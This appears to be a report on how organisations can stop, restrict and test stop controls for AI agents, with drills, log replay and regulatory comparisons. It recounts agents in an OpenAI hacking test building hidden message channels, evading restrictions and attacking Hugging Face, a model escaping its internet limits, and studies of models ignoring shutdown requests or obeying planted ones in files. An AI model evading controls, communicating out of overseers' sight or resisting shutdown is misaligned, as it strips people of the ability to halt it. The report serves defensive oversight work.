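An escalator has one stop button that anyone may press, and stopping it is usually safe. Even so, in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Needless emergency stops can injure riders, so some escalators slow down gradually for routine stops.

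Halting a process plant abruptly is dangerous, so engineers write an ordered shutdown sequence in advance. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. The person who notices a danger may not be able to order a shutdown. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order it. A customer service clerk who notices an agent's mistakes needs a similar way to reach whoever can halt the agent.

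Stopping a train also requires coordination, since a stationary train endangers the one behind it. The passenger alarm on current trains applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get off safely. This design is sensible, but it can fail if nobody acknowledges the alarm. At London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Someone who presses an agent's stop button and sees nothing happen may also improvise, perhaps by cutting the power halfway through a payment.

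The developer of an AI agent, the organisation using it and the infrastructure provider can each stop part of its activity, but none of them can stop all of it. The agent may also work around a halt.

New connections can change which kind of stop an agent needs. A single stop button is enough for an agent that drafts replies. If the agent starts moving records between databases, it needs shutdown steps in a set order. Once other systems wait for its output, someone has to coordinate the stop with them. Once other companies' agents act on its requests, the stop depends partly on those companies.

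### How long dependent systems can wait

To test whether a stop is practical, a reviewer can check whether each system that relies on the agent can do without it for as long as a fallback takes to start. If a system cannot, stopping the agent will interrupt service, and operators will hesitate to do it however easy the switch is to use.

Suppose a patient transport service uses an agent to assign 40 journeys an hour. Drivers always have their next 30 minutes of work, so the service can tolerate a halt of that length. Setting up manual dispatch takes two hours, because staff have to come in, reconstruct the bookings and phone the drivers. An administrator can halt the agent with one click, but drivers would run out of assigned work after 30 minutes and have none for the next 90, so about 60 patients would miss their journeys.

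A supervisor notices that the agent is sending some drivers to the wrong address. She can halt it now and lose the 60 journeys, or call in the staff and leave the agent running for another 90 minutes, so that the drivers' remaining work covers the last half hour. If one journey in ten is wrong, waiting spoils six journeys, and she is right to wait. If a wrong journey does five times as much harm as a missed one, she should halt the agent now when more than one in five is wrong. She probably won't know the error rate, so she may hesitate when she should halt it.

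That delay is part of the stop time. If detecting the problem, deciding to stop and halting the agent would otherwise take 15 minutes, waiting for the fallback brings the total to 105 minutes. For a maximum loss of $10,000, the threshold from the section on write access falls from about $667 at risk per minute to about $95.

The service could close the gap by giving drivers two hours of work in advance, but this would make the schedule less flexible. It could instead shorten the gap by copying the schedule to a spreadsheet every ten minutes and keeping a trained dispatcher on duty, which might cut the set-up time to 25 minutes. Either way, the fallback has to work without the agent. A second agent built on the same model could make the same mistakes, and a dispatcher who reads the schedule through the agent's account would lose access when someone revokes that account.

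The gap can be much harder to close when the agent is part of a live control loop, where it repeatedly measures something and adjusts it. Suppose an agent controls the cooling in a cold store and turns it down when electricity is expensive. If someone halts the agent then, the cooling may stay low and the food may spoil. An ordinary thermostat that takes over automatically when the agent's signal stops removes the need for a person to do so. Lu warned that a program triggered by a missing signal can start unwanted activity after a halt, but the thermostat is triggered the same way and makes the halt safe. A reviewer therefore has to know what each of these programs does before disabling it.

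An agent's earlier actions may also make a fallback necessary. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover, and the population has no other supply. The scenario is hypothetical, but Perez notes that a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026, with no AI involved.

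### Half-finished transactions and safe states

When someone buys a table from the furniture shop, the agent takes the payment, reserves the table, books a van and sends a confirmation. If the agent is stopped right after taking the payment, the customer has paid for a table that is still on sale. If it is stopped right after booking the van, the van will arrive at the home of a customer who never received a confirmation.

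A single database can usually avoid this by making several changes take effect together or not at all. The shop can't do that because the bank, the stock system and the delivery company each keep their own records. For every step, the shop has to decide in advance whether to finish the transaction, reverse it or pass it to a person.

The US grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 with immediate effect, but Perez notes that aircraft already in the air could complete their "soonest planned landing". This stopped new flights without creating a new danger for people already in the air. A stop procedure for an agent can similarly refuse new orders while finishing those in progress, provided the agent is not making those orders worse.

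"Halt in a safe state" is too vague as an instruction, because the safe state differs for each connection:

| Connection | If someone simply cuts it | A possible safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Customers have paid for orders that nobody will complete | No new payments, and a person completes or refunds each open order |
| Stock system | Reserved furniture stays off sale | Each reservation matches a paid order or has been released |
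| Delivery company | Vans arrive for cancelled orders | The company has confirmed or cancelled each booking |
| Website prices | Pages show no price, or a wrong one | The last prices that a person approved, with a date when they expire |
| Cold store controls | Cooling stays at its last setting | A thermostat holds a fixed temperature |

A safe state also has to last. Perez describes the July 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an engineer parked a crude oil train on a slope. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When a fire broke out, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the locomotive down. The air leaked out and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and explosions killed 47 people.

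The stopped train was safe only while something else kept running. A halted agent can leave a similar problem. Suppose the shop puts its open supplier orders on hold, but the supplier automatically confirms any order held for 24 hours. The hold is safe for only those 24 hours, so the inventory should record when it ends and who has to act before then.

### Full stop or graduated restriction

If a full stop is too disruptive, an organisation can restrict the agent instead by making it read-only, removing one tool or lowering its limits. Regulators have used both approaches. The 737 MAX order withdrew the whole fleet, while the 2023 US recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature left the cars on the road and added driver alerts and restrictions through a software update.

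The main advantage of a full stop is that a supervisor can order one without knowing which tool is at fault. Staff also have only one procedure to practise, and a full stop halts harmful activity that nobody has noticed yet, as long as it reaches everything the agent has started. It works badly when important services depend on the agent, because people will then delay ordering the stop.

A full stop may also affect far more than the problem requires. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An organisation that has not built finer controls before an emergency may have no option but a full stop.

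Restricting an agent costs less than stopping it, so people can do it earlier and on weaker evidence. Suppose nine out of ten warnings are false alarms, a full stop costs $20,000 in lost service, and a restriction costs $500. Over ten warnings, full stops would waste $180,000 on false alarms, while restrictions would waste $4,500. Staff who expect the larger loss will soon start ignoring warnings.

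A restriction fails if the organisation has misjudged how the agent causes harm. An agent that has lost its email tool may still be able to send messages through a browser, and a read-only agent can still leak what it reads. A restriction can also leave work half-finished, for example if the organisation lowers the refund limit while the agent is correcting duplicate charges.

Many people who publicly argue for one approach sell products that support it. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes CrowdStrike's new AI Kill Switch, which ends an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. In the same article, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a rival that sells threat detection, replies that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

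In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells tools for seeing what agents do, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and recommends local controls. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, which sells digital identities, suggests giving each agent an identity and limiting its access to specific resources. Before CrowdStrike launched its switch, SiliconANGLE reported a company representative as saying that it had no kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect, while he promoted its product for giving agents identities.

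Despite these interests, Parnes is right that a switch is useless until someone knows when to press it, and a full stop can be necessary even when detection is perfect. But neither Cybernews nor IT Brew reports a test of these products, so a buyer should ask how long each one took to halt an agent like theirs and what kept running afterwards.

The choice between restricting an agent and stopping it completely should depend mainly on how well the organisation understands the failure. If the agent makes a familiar mistake through one known tool, removing that tool is usually enough. If it has got around a control, or nobody can explain how it did something, the organisation should stop it completely, because a restriction blocks only the routes people know about. If the agent can't be stopped until a fallback is running, the organisation can restrict it immediately, start the fallback, and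 stop the agent when the fallback is ready.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, mentioned in the previous section, shows how restrictions can fail when an organisation does not know how its agents are connected. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' records for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

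OpenAI meant to isolate the agents during its hacking test, but they all got software from the same internal store. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the store was not designed to keep its users apart. Agents started using it to leave each other messages. A diagram of the planned connections would have shown each agent linked to the store and no links between agents, but any two agents that can write to and read from the same place can communicate.

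OpenAI had several chances to notice this. An internal team saw some of the messages in late May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after heavy activity made the store unavailable, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about.

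Rebuilding the store also erased the agents' messages, but only as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages.

Over the following days, the roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, but it did not identify whose agents they were. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and linked the two incidents the next day. By then, Hugging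 Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found.

An organisation can therefore defend itself against an agent without knowing who runs it. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and agents continued to attack OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. It is also unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the attack. OpenAI (2026) credits its team with stopping the activity there, while Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July for reasons they could not determine.

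OpenAI then took more than a week to finish its own stop. It blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that all work involving the main model's family had been shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version from the same family that the earlier steps had missed.

The restrictions of 5 and 6 July were a reasonable response to a break-in through known routes. They failed because the agents found new routes and the people in charge had not recognised communication between agents as part of the problem. Ending the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either, if OpenAI had later restarted the test with the same shared store.

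The evidence has limits. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could study and had the right to redact their report. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they did not verify OpenAI's account of its own response. Its account of the missed warnings is fairly credible because they reflect badly on the company. The agents under study were also unusual, since OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. An agent that processes orders is much less likely to look for a hidden channel, although it could still accidentally pick up another agent's notes from a shared folder.

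A reviewer should look for connections that are missing from the diagram. They can list every place that two agents can both read and at least one of them can write to, and treat those agents as connected. They can also compare access logs with the diagram and investigate any contact it doesn't explain. Unexplained contact should trigger a review even if it has done no harm.

### Triggers from new connections

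The people who create a new connection often don't manage the agent. A finance team might start using the furniture shop's stock forecasts without telling anyone. If each system needs its own credential to read the agent's output, the agent's owner will hear about new users when they request a credential. The owner won't hear about someone who copies the forecasts from a shared report, so the owner also needs to ask other teams from time to time whether they use the forecasts.

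Shared memory and messages need particular care because they can let one agent continue work that another has left unfinished. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should test stops while agents work as a team, since testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for links between organisations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act on all of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In the third, agents operate on the open internet with no central authority. An agent that moves from one setting to the next needs a new review even if it keeps the same tools, because its organisation can stop less of the activity by itself.

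Each of the following changes should trigger a review, which may take only a few minutes if the dependent system can easily wait for its fallback.

| Change | What the review must establish |
|---|---|
| A new system depends on the agent | How long it can wait at its busiest hour, how long its fallback takes to start, and the safe state for the connection |
| The agent joins a live control loop | What happens to the equipment when the agent's signal stops, and what takes over automatically |
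| The agent shares memory, messages or writable storage with other agents | Which agents could continue its work, and whether one order can halt them all |
| The agent gains a link to another organisation | Who can halt activity there, at what hours, and what neither side can stop |
| The organisation removes the manual fallback | What replaces it, and whether the agent can still be halted without a gap in service |

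An organisation can lose its manual fallback without deciding to remove it. The transport service's fallback might depend on four people who know how to dispatch by phone. If two of them leave and nobody trains replacements, setting up manual working may take four hours instead of two, which would widen the gap from 90 minutes to three and a half hours. The organisation should treat those departures as a change to the agent's stop control.

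## Testing the stop again after a change

When a change triggers a review, the reviewer has to decide which earlier test results are still valid. Repeating every test would be slow, but the stop may have passed the earlier ones under conditions that no longer exist. The easiest evidence to get is usually the organisation's existing log of the agent's past work.

### Replaying old logs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, examine how much a log can show about a change before anyone makes it. In their setup, a second model called a monitor scores the risk of each tool call before it runs, and a gate (a rule enforced by software) acts on the score. Suppose an organisation has let every call through so far and wants to add a gate that ends the run when a score exceeds 0.94. It can take each logged run, or episode, and apply the new gate to the recorded scores until it finds a step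 where the gate would have acted differently. There are three possible results:

- The gate never acts differently, so the logged outcome still holds.
- The gate stops the episode. The log shows what happened up to that step, and the organisation has to state what it assumes happens after a stop.
- The gate refuses a call but lets the agent continue. The rest of the log no longer applies, because the agent might do something else after a refusal.

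In the researchers' example, an episode has four steps, numbered 0 to 3, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate set at 0.94 stops the episode at step 2. Suppose the log records that the episode caused harm, but not when. The gate would have prevented harm at step 3 but acted too late to prevent harm at step 1. Logging thousands more episodes in the same way would not resolve this, but recording harm at each step would. With step-by-step records, 300 logged episodes were enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a stopping gate would keep harm to at most 6.4% of episodes. Without them, the lowest limit the researchers could show was 15.9%.

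Replaying logs can be enough to judge a stricter gate than the one they were collected under, but not a looser one. Suppose the gate at 0.94 is already in place and the organisation wants to raise the limit to 0.98. The log in the example now ends at step 2. The looser gate would let the call that scored 0.97 run, but there is no record of its effects or of what the agent would have done next. Zhao and colleagues advise organisations to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe.

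This is inconvenient because most changes that trigger a review loosen a restriction. If the furniture shop's agent gains a refund tool, its old logs contain no refunds. Approval records have a similar gap wherever a person refused a request.

### Rerunning only what the log leaves open

An organisation can fill some of these gaps without a full live test by saving the state of the agent's working environment before each risky step, then restoring it and running only the rest of the episode under the new rule. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 7,200 episodes of an agent doing command-line tasks. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent ran a command that broke the environment's rules, for example by accessing the network.

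One study compared two gates that refuse a risky call and let the agent try again. Under criteria set in advance, a gate would be approved only if the results showed that harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes and that the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate would refuse a call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | Between 24.4% and 34.5% | Between 10.0% and 45.1% |
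| Harm rate, with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with reruns and in the live test | Refuse | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, because both ranges include the 25% limit. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live test, and used half as many agent calls as a live test would have needed to reach both decisions reliably.

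That saving leaves out the calls that produced the log. With those included, the live test needed less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. The method therefore saves money mainly for organisations that keep such logs anyway, and they also have to store the saved states (about 440 gigabytes here). In all four of the paper's comparisons of this kind, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the reruns had predicted.

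Replay also assumes that nothing else changes. A newer model given the same inputs as the old one reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, although the old model reproduced all of them. An organisation that switches models should therefore expect to learn almost nothing about the new one by replaying old logs. Telling the agent about a gate can also change how often the gate ends an episode. The gate ended 181 of 400 episodes when the agent knew about it, compared with 153 when it didn't.

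The experiments used agents from one family of open-weight models, in a command-line environment and a simulated airline booking system. None of the agents was trying to evade oversight, so the results do not show how well replay would predict the behaviour of an agent that was.

The most important assumption for a stop control is that a stopped episode does no further harm. The researchers state this assumption but do not test it, and earlier sections gave many reasons to doubt it, such as queued orders and tokens that remain valid. In one log of 1,000 episodes, replay predicted harm in 3.9% with a stopping gate, and the gate stopped another 372 episodes before they had done any harm. The total would rise to 7.6% if one in ten of those 372 caused harm after the stop, and would exceed 10% if one in six did. Measuring that share requires testing the stop itself.

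### Asking the model to stop

If a stop depends on the model's cooperation, someone has to test whether the model still cooperates. The *ShutdownMod* method of Biyani and colleagues does this by inserting a shutdown request partway through a recorded agent session and giving the conversation to the model being tested. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator.

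The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sets: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They used six differently worded requests, each at ten points in the session, for a total of 63,000 evaluations.

| Task set | Did not comply | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.8% | 96.8% |
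| Terminal-Bench 2 | 3.6% | 90.3% |
| SWE-chat | 1.4% | 96.7% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some replies, such as empty or malformed ones, neither registered a stop nor continued the task. Leaving these out of the non-compliance figure is fair when measuring whether models resist shutdown. But an operator needs a registered stop, and on Terminal-Bench nearly one request in ten did not produce one.

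The rates behind these averages vary widely by model and test set. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of stop requests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets. The effect of the request's wording also varied by test set. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of requests that cited a production emergency and 3.5% of plain requests to stop. On SWE-chat, it failed to comply with plain requests more often than emergency ones (18.2% versus 5.6%). Testing a single wording in a single setting could therefore make the same model look either reliable or unreliable.

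The study did not vary permissions. The three sets differ in their tasks, in how the model receives the request, and in how the researchers score the reply, so it is unclear which of these caused the differences in compliance. It is reasonable to infer that a new permission could also affect compliance by moving an agent into a different kind of work. For example, a customer service agent that gains command-line access starts doing tasks more like those in Terminal-Bench. That is reason enough to test the stop again, but the study's results cannot be used to predict the new compliance rate.

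### Genuine and planted requests

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version without signatures, in which the request was plain text from an unidentified sender. Non-compliance was higher than with signed requests in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5, up from zero for Fable 5. In 77% of the non-compliant replies, the model neither refused nor asked for a delay, so an operator watching for a refusal would have missed them. These runs also lacked the instructions that identified a trusted operator, so the missing signature may not explain the whole difference.

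Even in the main runs, where signatures were available, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

The researchers then hid shutdown requests, again without signatures, in files and query results that agents read during their tasks. An agent should ignore such a request, because anyone who can edit the file could have written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Qwen never stopped. A model that stops readily may therefore also obey a planted request. When an agent gains access to a new inbox or website, the organisation should test planted requests as well as genuine ones, because the new access could let outsiders halt a service that other people depend on.

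*ShutdownMod* doesn't test whether an agent would try to prevent a stop request, since its models had no access to the shutdown mechanism, while those in the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues did. It also doesn't interrupt any live process. The researchers blocked the models' commands and recorded only their replies, so a reply that registers a stop does not show that scheduled jobs, sub-agents or connected services would have halted.

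An organisation that uses the method should use its own recorded sessions where it can. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so realistic sessions are probably better evidence. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their ratings averaged 95% or higher for the two benchmarks, 79% for SWE-chat and 81% for transcripts of real use.

### A stop drill, step by step

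A stop drill tests what happens after an agent is ordered to stop. Homeland Security Newswire counts a drill as passed only if the agent can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything. An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

In Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, the drill uses harmless simulated changes. An employee gives the agent several of them, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. The furniture shop could build on this with a copy of its systems and test accounts at its bank, its chair supplier and its delivery company:

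1. Write down what counts as a pass: the longest acceptable stop time, the safe state for each connection, and who will check them. If staff decide this afterwards, they may be tempted to accept whatever happened.

2. Put several agents to work together. The purchasing agent starts sub-agents, schedules the 2 a.m. price job and places an order that waits in a queue. The customer service agent uses the same translation agent as purchasing does.

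3. Introduce a fault, such as duplicate chair orders, without telling the supervisor when it will happen. If she knows, the drill will measure how quickly the button works but not how quickly anyone decides to press it.

4. In a separate run, have the drill's leader order the stop at an awkward moment. Good choices are just after the agent has taken a payment but before it has reserved the table, just after it has renewed a token, or while one sub-agent is starting another. A supervisor who chooses her own moment will rarely hit the worst one.

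5. Record four times: when the first wrong order took effect, when an alert appeared, when someone ordered the stop, and when the last action took effect. The final time should come from the records of the bank and supplier accounts, because the harness cannot show what other systems did after it stopped.

6. Check what is left. Someone who does not run the agents should try every token and look for every job and sub-agent in the inventory. They should also wait until after 2 a.m., since a check five minutes after the stop would not reveal whether the price job still runs.

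7. Recover. Staff switch to the fallback, bring every open order to its safe state and restart the agents.

Suppose the first duplicate order takes effect at 14:00, an alert appears at 14:06, the supervisor orders the stop at 14:09, and the harness reports success at 14:10. But the supplier's test account shows that a sub-agent with an old token placed its last order at 14:31. The stop time is therefore 31 minutes, though the shop's own dashboard suggests ten. For a maximum loss of $10,000, the longer stop time lowers the threshold from $1,000 at risk per minute to about $323.

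The agents should start the drill with the kind of files and unfinished work they would normally have. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an agent that took over a task from another agent broke the rules in 11.5% of runs, compared with 17.8% when it started from a clean workspace. The clean workspace made the agent look worse in this experiment, but it could have the opposite effect in others.

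A drill with a cooperative model doesn't show whether the stop would work on an uncooperative one. To test that, the organisation can replace the model with a short program that keeps calling every tool after the stop. If any call succeeds, the stop depends on the model's cooperation.

Recovery is easy to skip because the danger seems to have passed. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, and does not correct records it has already changed. Staff therefore need to practise finding out whether each payment is pending, complete or can still be recalled. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* says operators should show, under stress, that they can keep essential services going without the AI. Before restarting the agents, staff should also check that the alerts, logs and stop controls still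 work. US government agencies included this check in voluntary guidance of October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows why a drill should start with the first harmful action, not with the order to stop. A research model found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped at all. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

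OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room. Before a model produces any output for a research job, the software running the model checks with Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the job. OpenAI says a stop takes effect within 35 seconds and does not depend on the job obeying an instruction. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the stop order, and that the program using the model may keep running without it. OpenAI has not published independent test results.

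The halt is also a small part of the time needed to stop a run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI announced in August. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both stages take the full time, the 35-second halt is about 1% of the total, so practising the decision could save far more time than reducing the halt to zero, which is OpenAI's aim.

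The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports two other features that a drill could test. If Control Room fails, it is supposed to block all requests until it recovers, although in October this applied only to research on the most advanced models. OpenAI also says it checks continuously for models running outside the system. An organisation with a similar control could switch it off and see whether its agents halt, then start an unregistered test agent and see how long it takes anyone to find it.

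### What a run without failures proves

If the stop works in every drill, the organisation still has to decide how much confidence that justifies. Suppose the stop fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials have not ruled out at 95% confidence:

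> Highest remaining failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

| Trials, all successful | The stop could still fail up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of the time |
| 12 | 22% of the time |
| 60 | 4.9% of the time |
| 300 | 1% of the time |
| 3,000 | 0.1% of the time |

If the stop works in all 60 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. With one failure, it could be as high as about 7.7%. Monthly drills therefore leave a lot of uncertainty even after a year, and a single successful drill shows only that the stop can work.

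The trials also have to be independent. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 produced no non-compliant replies in 3,000 evaluations, which would put its non-compliance rate below 0.1% if the evaluations were all independent. But they came from only 50 tasks. If the model's replies on the same task always matched, there would be only 50 separate trials, and the upper limit would be 5.8%. Similarly, 60 drills with one supervisor on one afternoon are weak evidence of how her colleague would respond at night.

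An organisation can test the automatic parts of the stop many more times if it tests them separately. Software can issue a token, revoke it and try to use it 300 times in a night, whereas people can manage only a few full drills a year. The organisation then has to combine the results, because a stop usually needs every part to work. If three parts each fail 5% of the time, independently of one another, the whole stop fails about 14% of the time.

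Separate tests also make it easier to see which results still apply after a change. If the shop connects its agent to a second delivery company, its 300 successful token tests at the bank still count, provided the change did not affect how the bank checks tokens. The shop has not yet tested the new connection. The full drills now count for less, because none of them included a van booking at the new company.

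### Which test each change calls for

The test should focus on what the change affects. In the table below, a test of the automatic halt is one where software enforced the stop without the model's cooperation.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still counts | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter rule that stops the agent | Logs, if they record when harm occurred | Replay the logs |
| A stricter rule that refuses an action and lets the agent continue | Episodes in which the rule would not have acted | Rerun the other episodes from saved states |
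| Higher limits or fewer approvals | Episodes in which the old limit or approver blocked nothing | Run the agent on a copy with realistic volumes, and measure the full stop time |
| A new tool, credential, scheduling right or right to start sub-agents | Tests of the parts that the change leaves alone | Hold a drill in which the agent is using the new right when the stop comes |
| A new model | Tests of the automatic halt | Insert stop requests into recorded sessions, then hold a drill |
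| A new kind of work, or a new source of outside text | Tests of the automatic halt | Test genuine and planted stop requests in the new setting |
| New operating hours, new staff or more agents per supervisor | Tests of the automatic halt | Hold an unannounced drill under the new conditions |
| Shared memory, or a system that depends on the agent | Tests of each agent alone, as partial evidence | Hold a drill with every connected agent, and run the fallback |
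| A path from the agent to its stop control | None that depends on the exposed part | Close the path, try to use it from the agent's account, and repeat the tests of the exposed part |

One drill can test the stop against several changes if all of them are in use when the stop is triggered. This saves time, but if the drill fails, the organisation may have to reverse the changes one at a time to find the cause.

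## How older industries decide which changes need review

Chemical plants, nuclear plants, trading firms and makers of medical devices also modify systems that someone may have to stop quickly. Regulators have given each industry a rule for deciding which changes need review before they are made. The rules differ mainly in how much is decided before anyone proposes a change. The strictest requires review of every change that isn't exempt, two leave more to judgement, and under the last, regulators approve a range of changes in advance.

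### Chemical plants: everything except a replacement in kind

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, applies to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, a process that engineers call management of change. The only exemption is a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the design specification. A plant can replace a worn valve with one of the same specified size, material and pressure rating without a review, but a larger valve needs review even if it is better.

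Before making a change, the employer has to address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The operating instructions cover emergency shutdown, including when to order one and which qualified operators carry it out. If a change affects the shutdown, the employer therefore has to update those instructions, and must train the affected workers before restarting. After a larger modification, someone must also confirm that the emergency procedures are adequate before dangerous chemicals enter the equipment. An agent's owner could use almost the same wording for changes to the agent.

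Reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions may also need the same analysis under the rule, according to *Does OSHA management of change matter if I don't run a refinery*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips. A 2009 government memorandum explains when they do, but the guide's author suspects that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel professionals have read it.

For an agent, a new credential with the same rights and expiry time would be a replacement in kind. A new model is much harder to exempt from review. A specification can list what a plant needs from a valve, but few organisations could list everything they rely on a model to do and not do. Without that list, they can't show that a new model meets the same requirements as the old one.

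### Nuclear plants: eight questions

A US nuclear plant can make many changes without asking its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents that engineers have analysed. If the change does not require new technical specifications in the licence, the operator works through eight questions:

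- Would an analysed accident become more than minimally more frequent?
- Would safety equipment become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
- Would an analysed accident have more than minimally worse consequences?
- Would a malfunction of safety equipment have more than minimally worse consequences?
- Could the change create a new type of accident?
- Could it create a malfunction with a new kind of result?
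- Would it exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material?
- Would it depart from the methods used in the safety analysis?

A single "yes" means the operator needs a licence amendment before going ahead. If every answer is "no", the operator may proceed but must write down why and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. An organisation that screens changes to an agent should keep the same kind of record. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a reviewer passed a change or never looked at it.

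Two of the rule's definitions are useful for stop controls. "Change" includes removing something, so the questions would also apply to a reduction in an agent's access. The procedures in the safety report include the operators' assumed actions and response times. If an organisation had assumed that someone could halt its agent within 15 minutes, anything that made this take longer would count as a change to the procedure.

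The rule does not define "minimal", and each change that passes becomes part of the safety report used to judge the next one. A series of small increases in risk could therefore pass one by one, like the repeated 20% increases that stayed below a 25% threshold in an earlier example. Other limits in the licence might prevent this, but the questions about frequency would not. An agent's owner can avoid the problem by comparing every change with the reviewed configuration.

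The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal from July 2026, would let operators use calculated risk figures to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. The Commission expects to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Most agent deployers could not use such figures because they run too few stop drills to detect a small increase in how often stops fail.

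### Trading firms: substantial updates

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires EU firms that use trading algorithms to test any "substantial update" away from the live market before deploying it. A person chosen by senior management must also authorise the update. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the rules of the exchanges it uses, works in stressed markets and can be switched off where necessary. The firm must also run further tests if its access to an exchange changes substantially, even if the algorithm stays the same.

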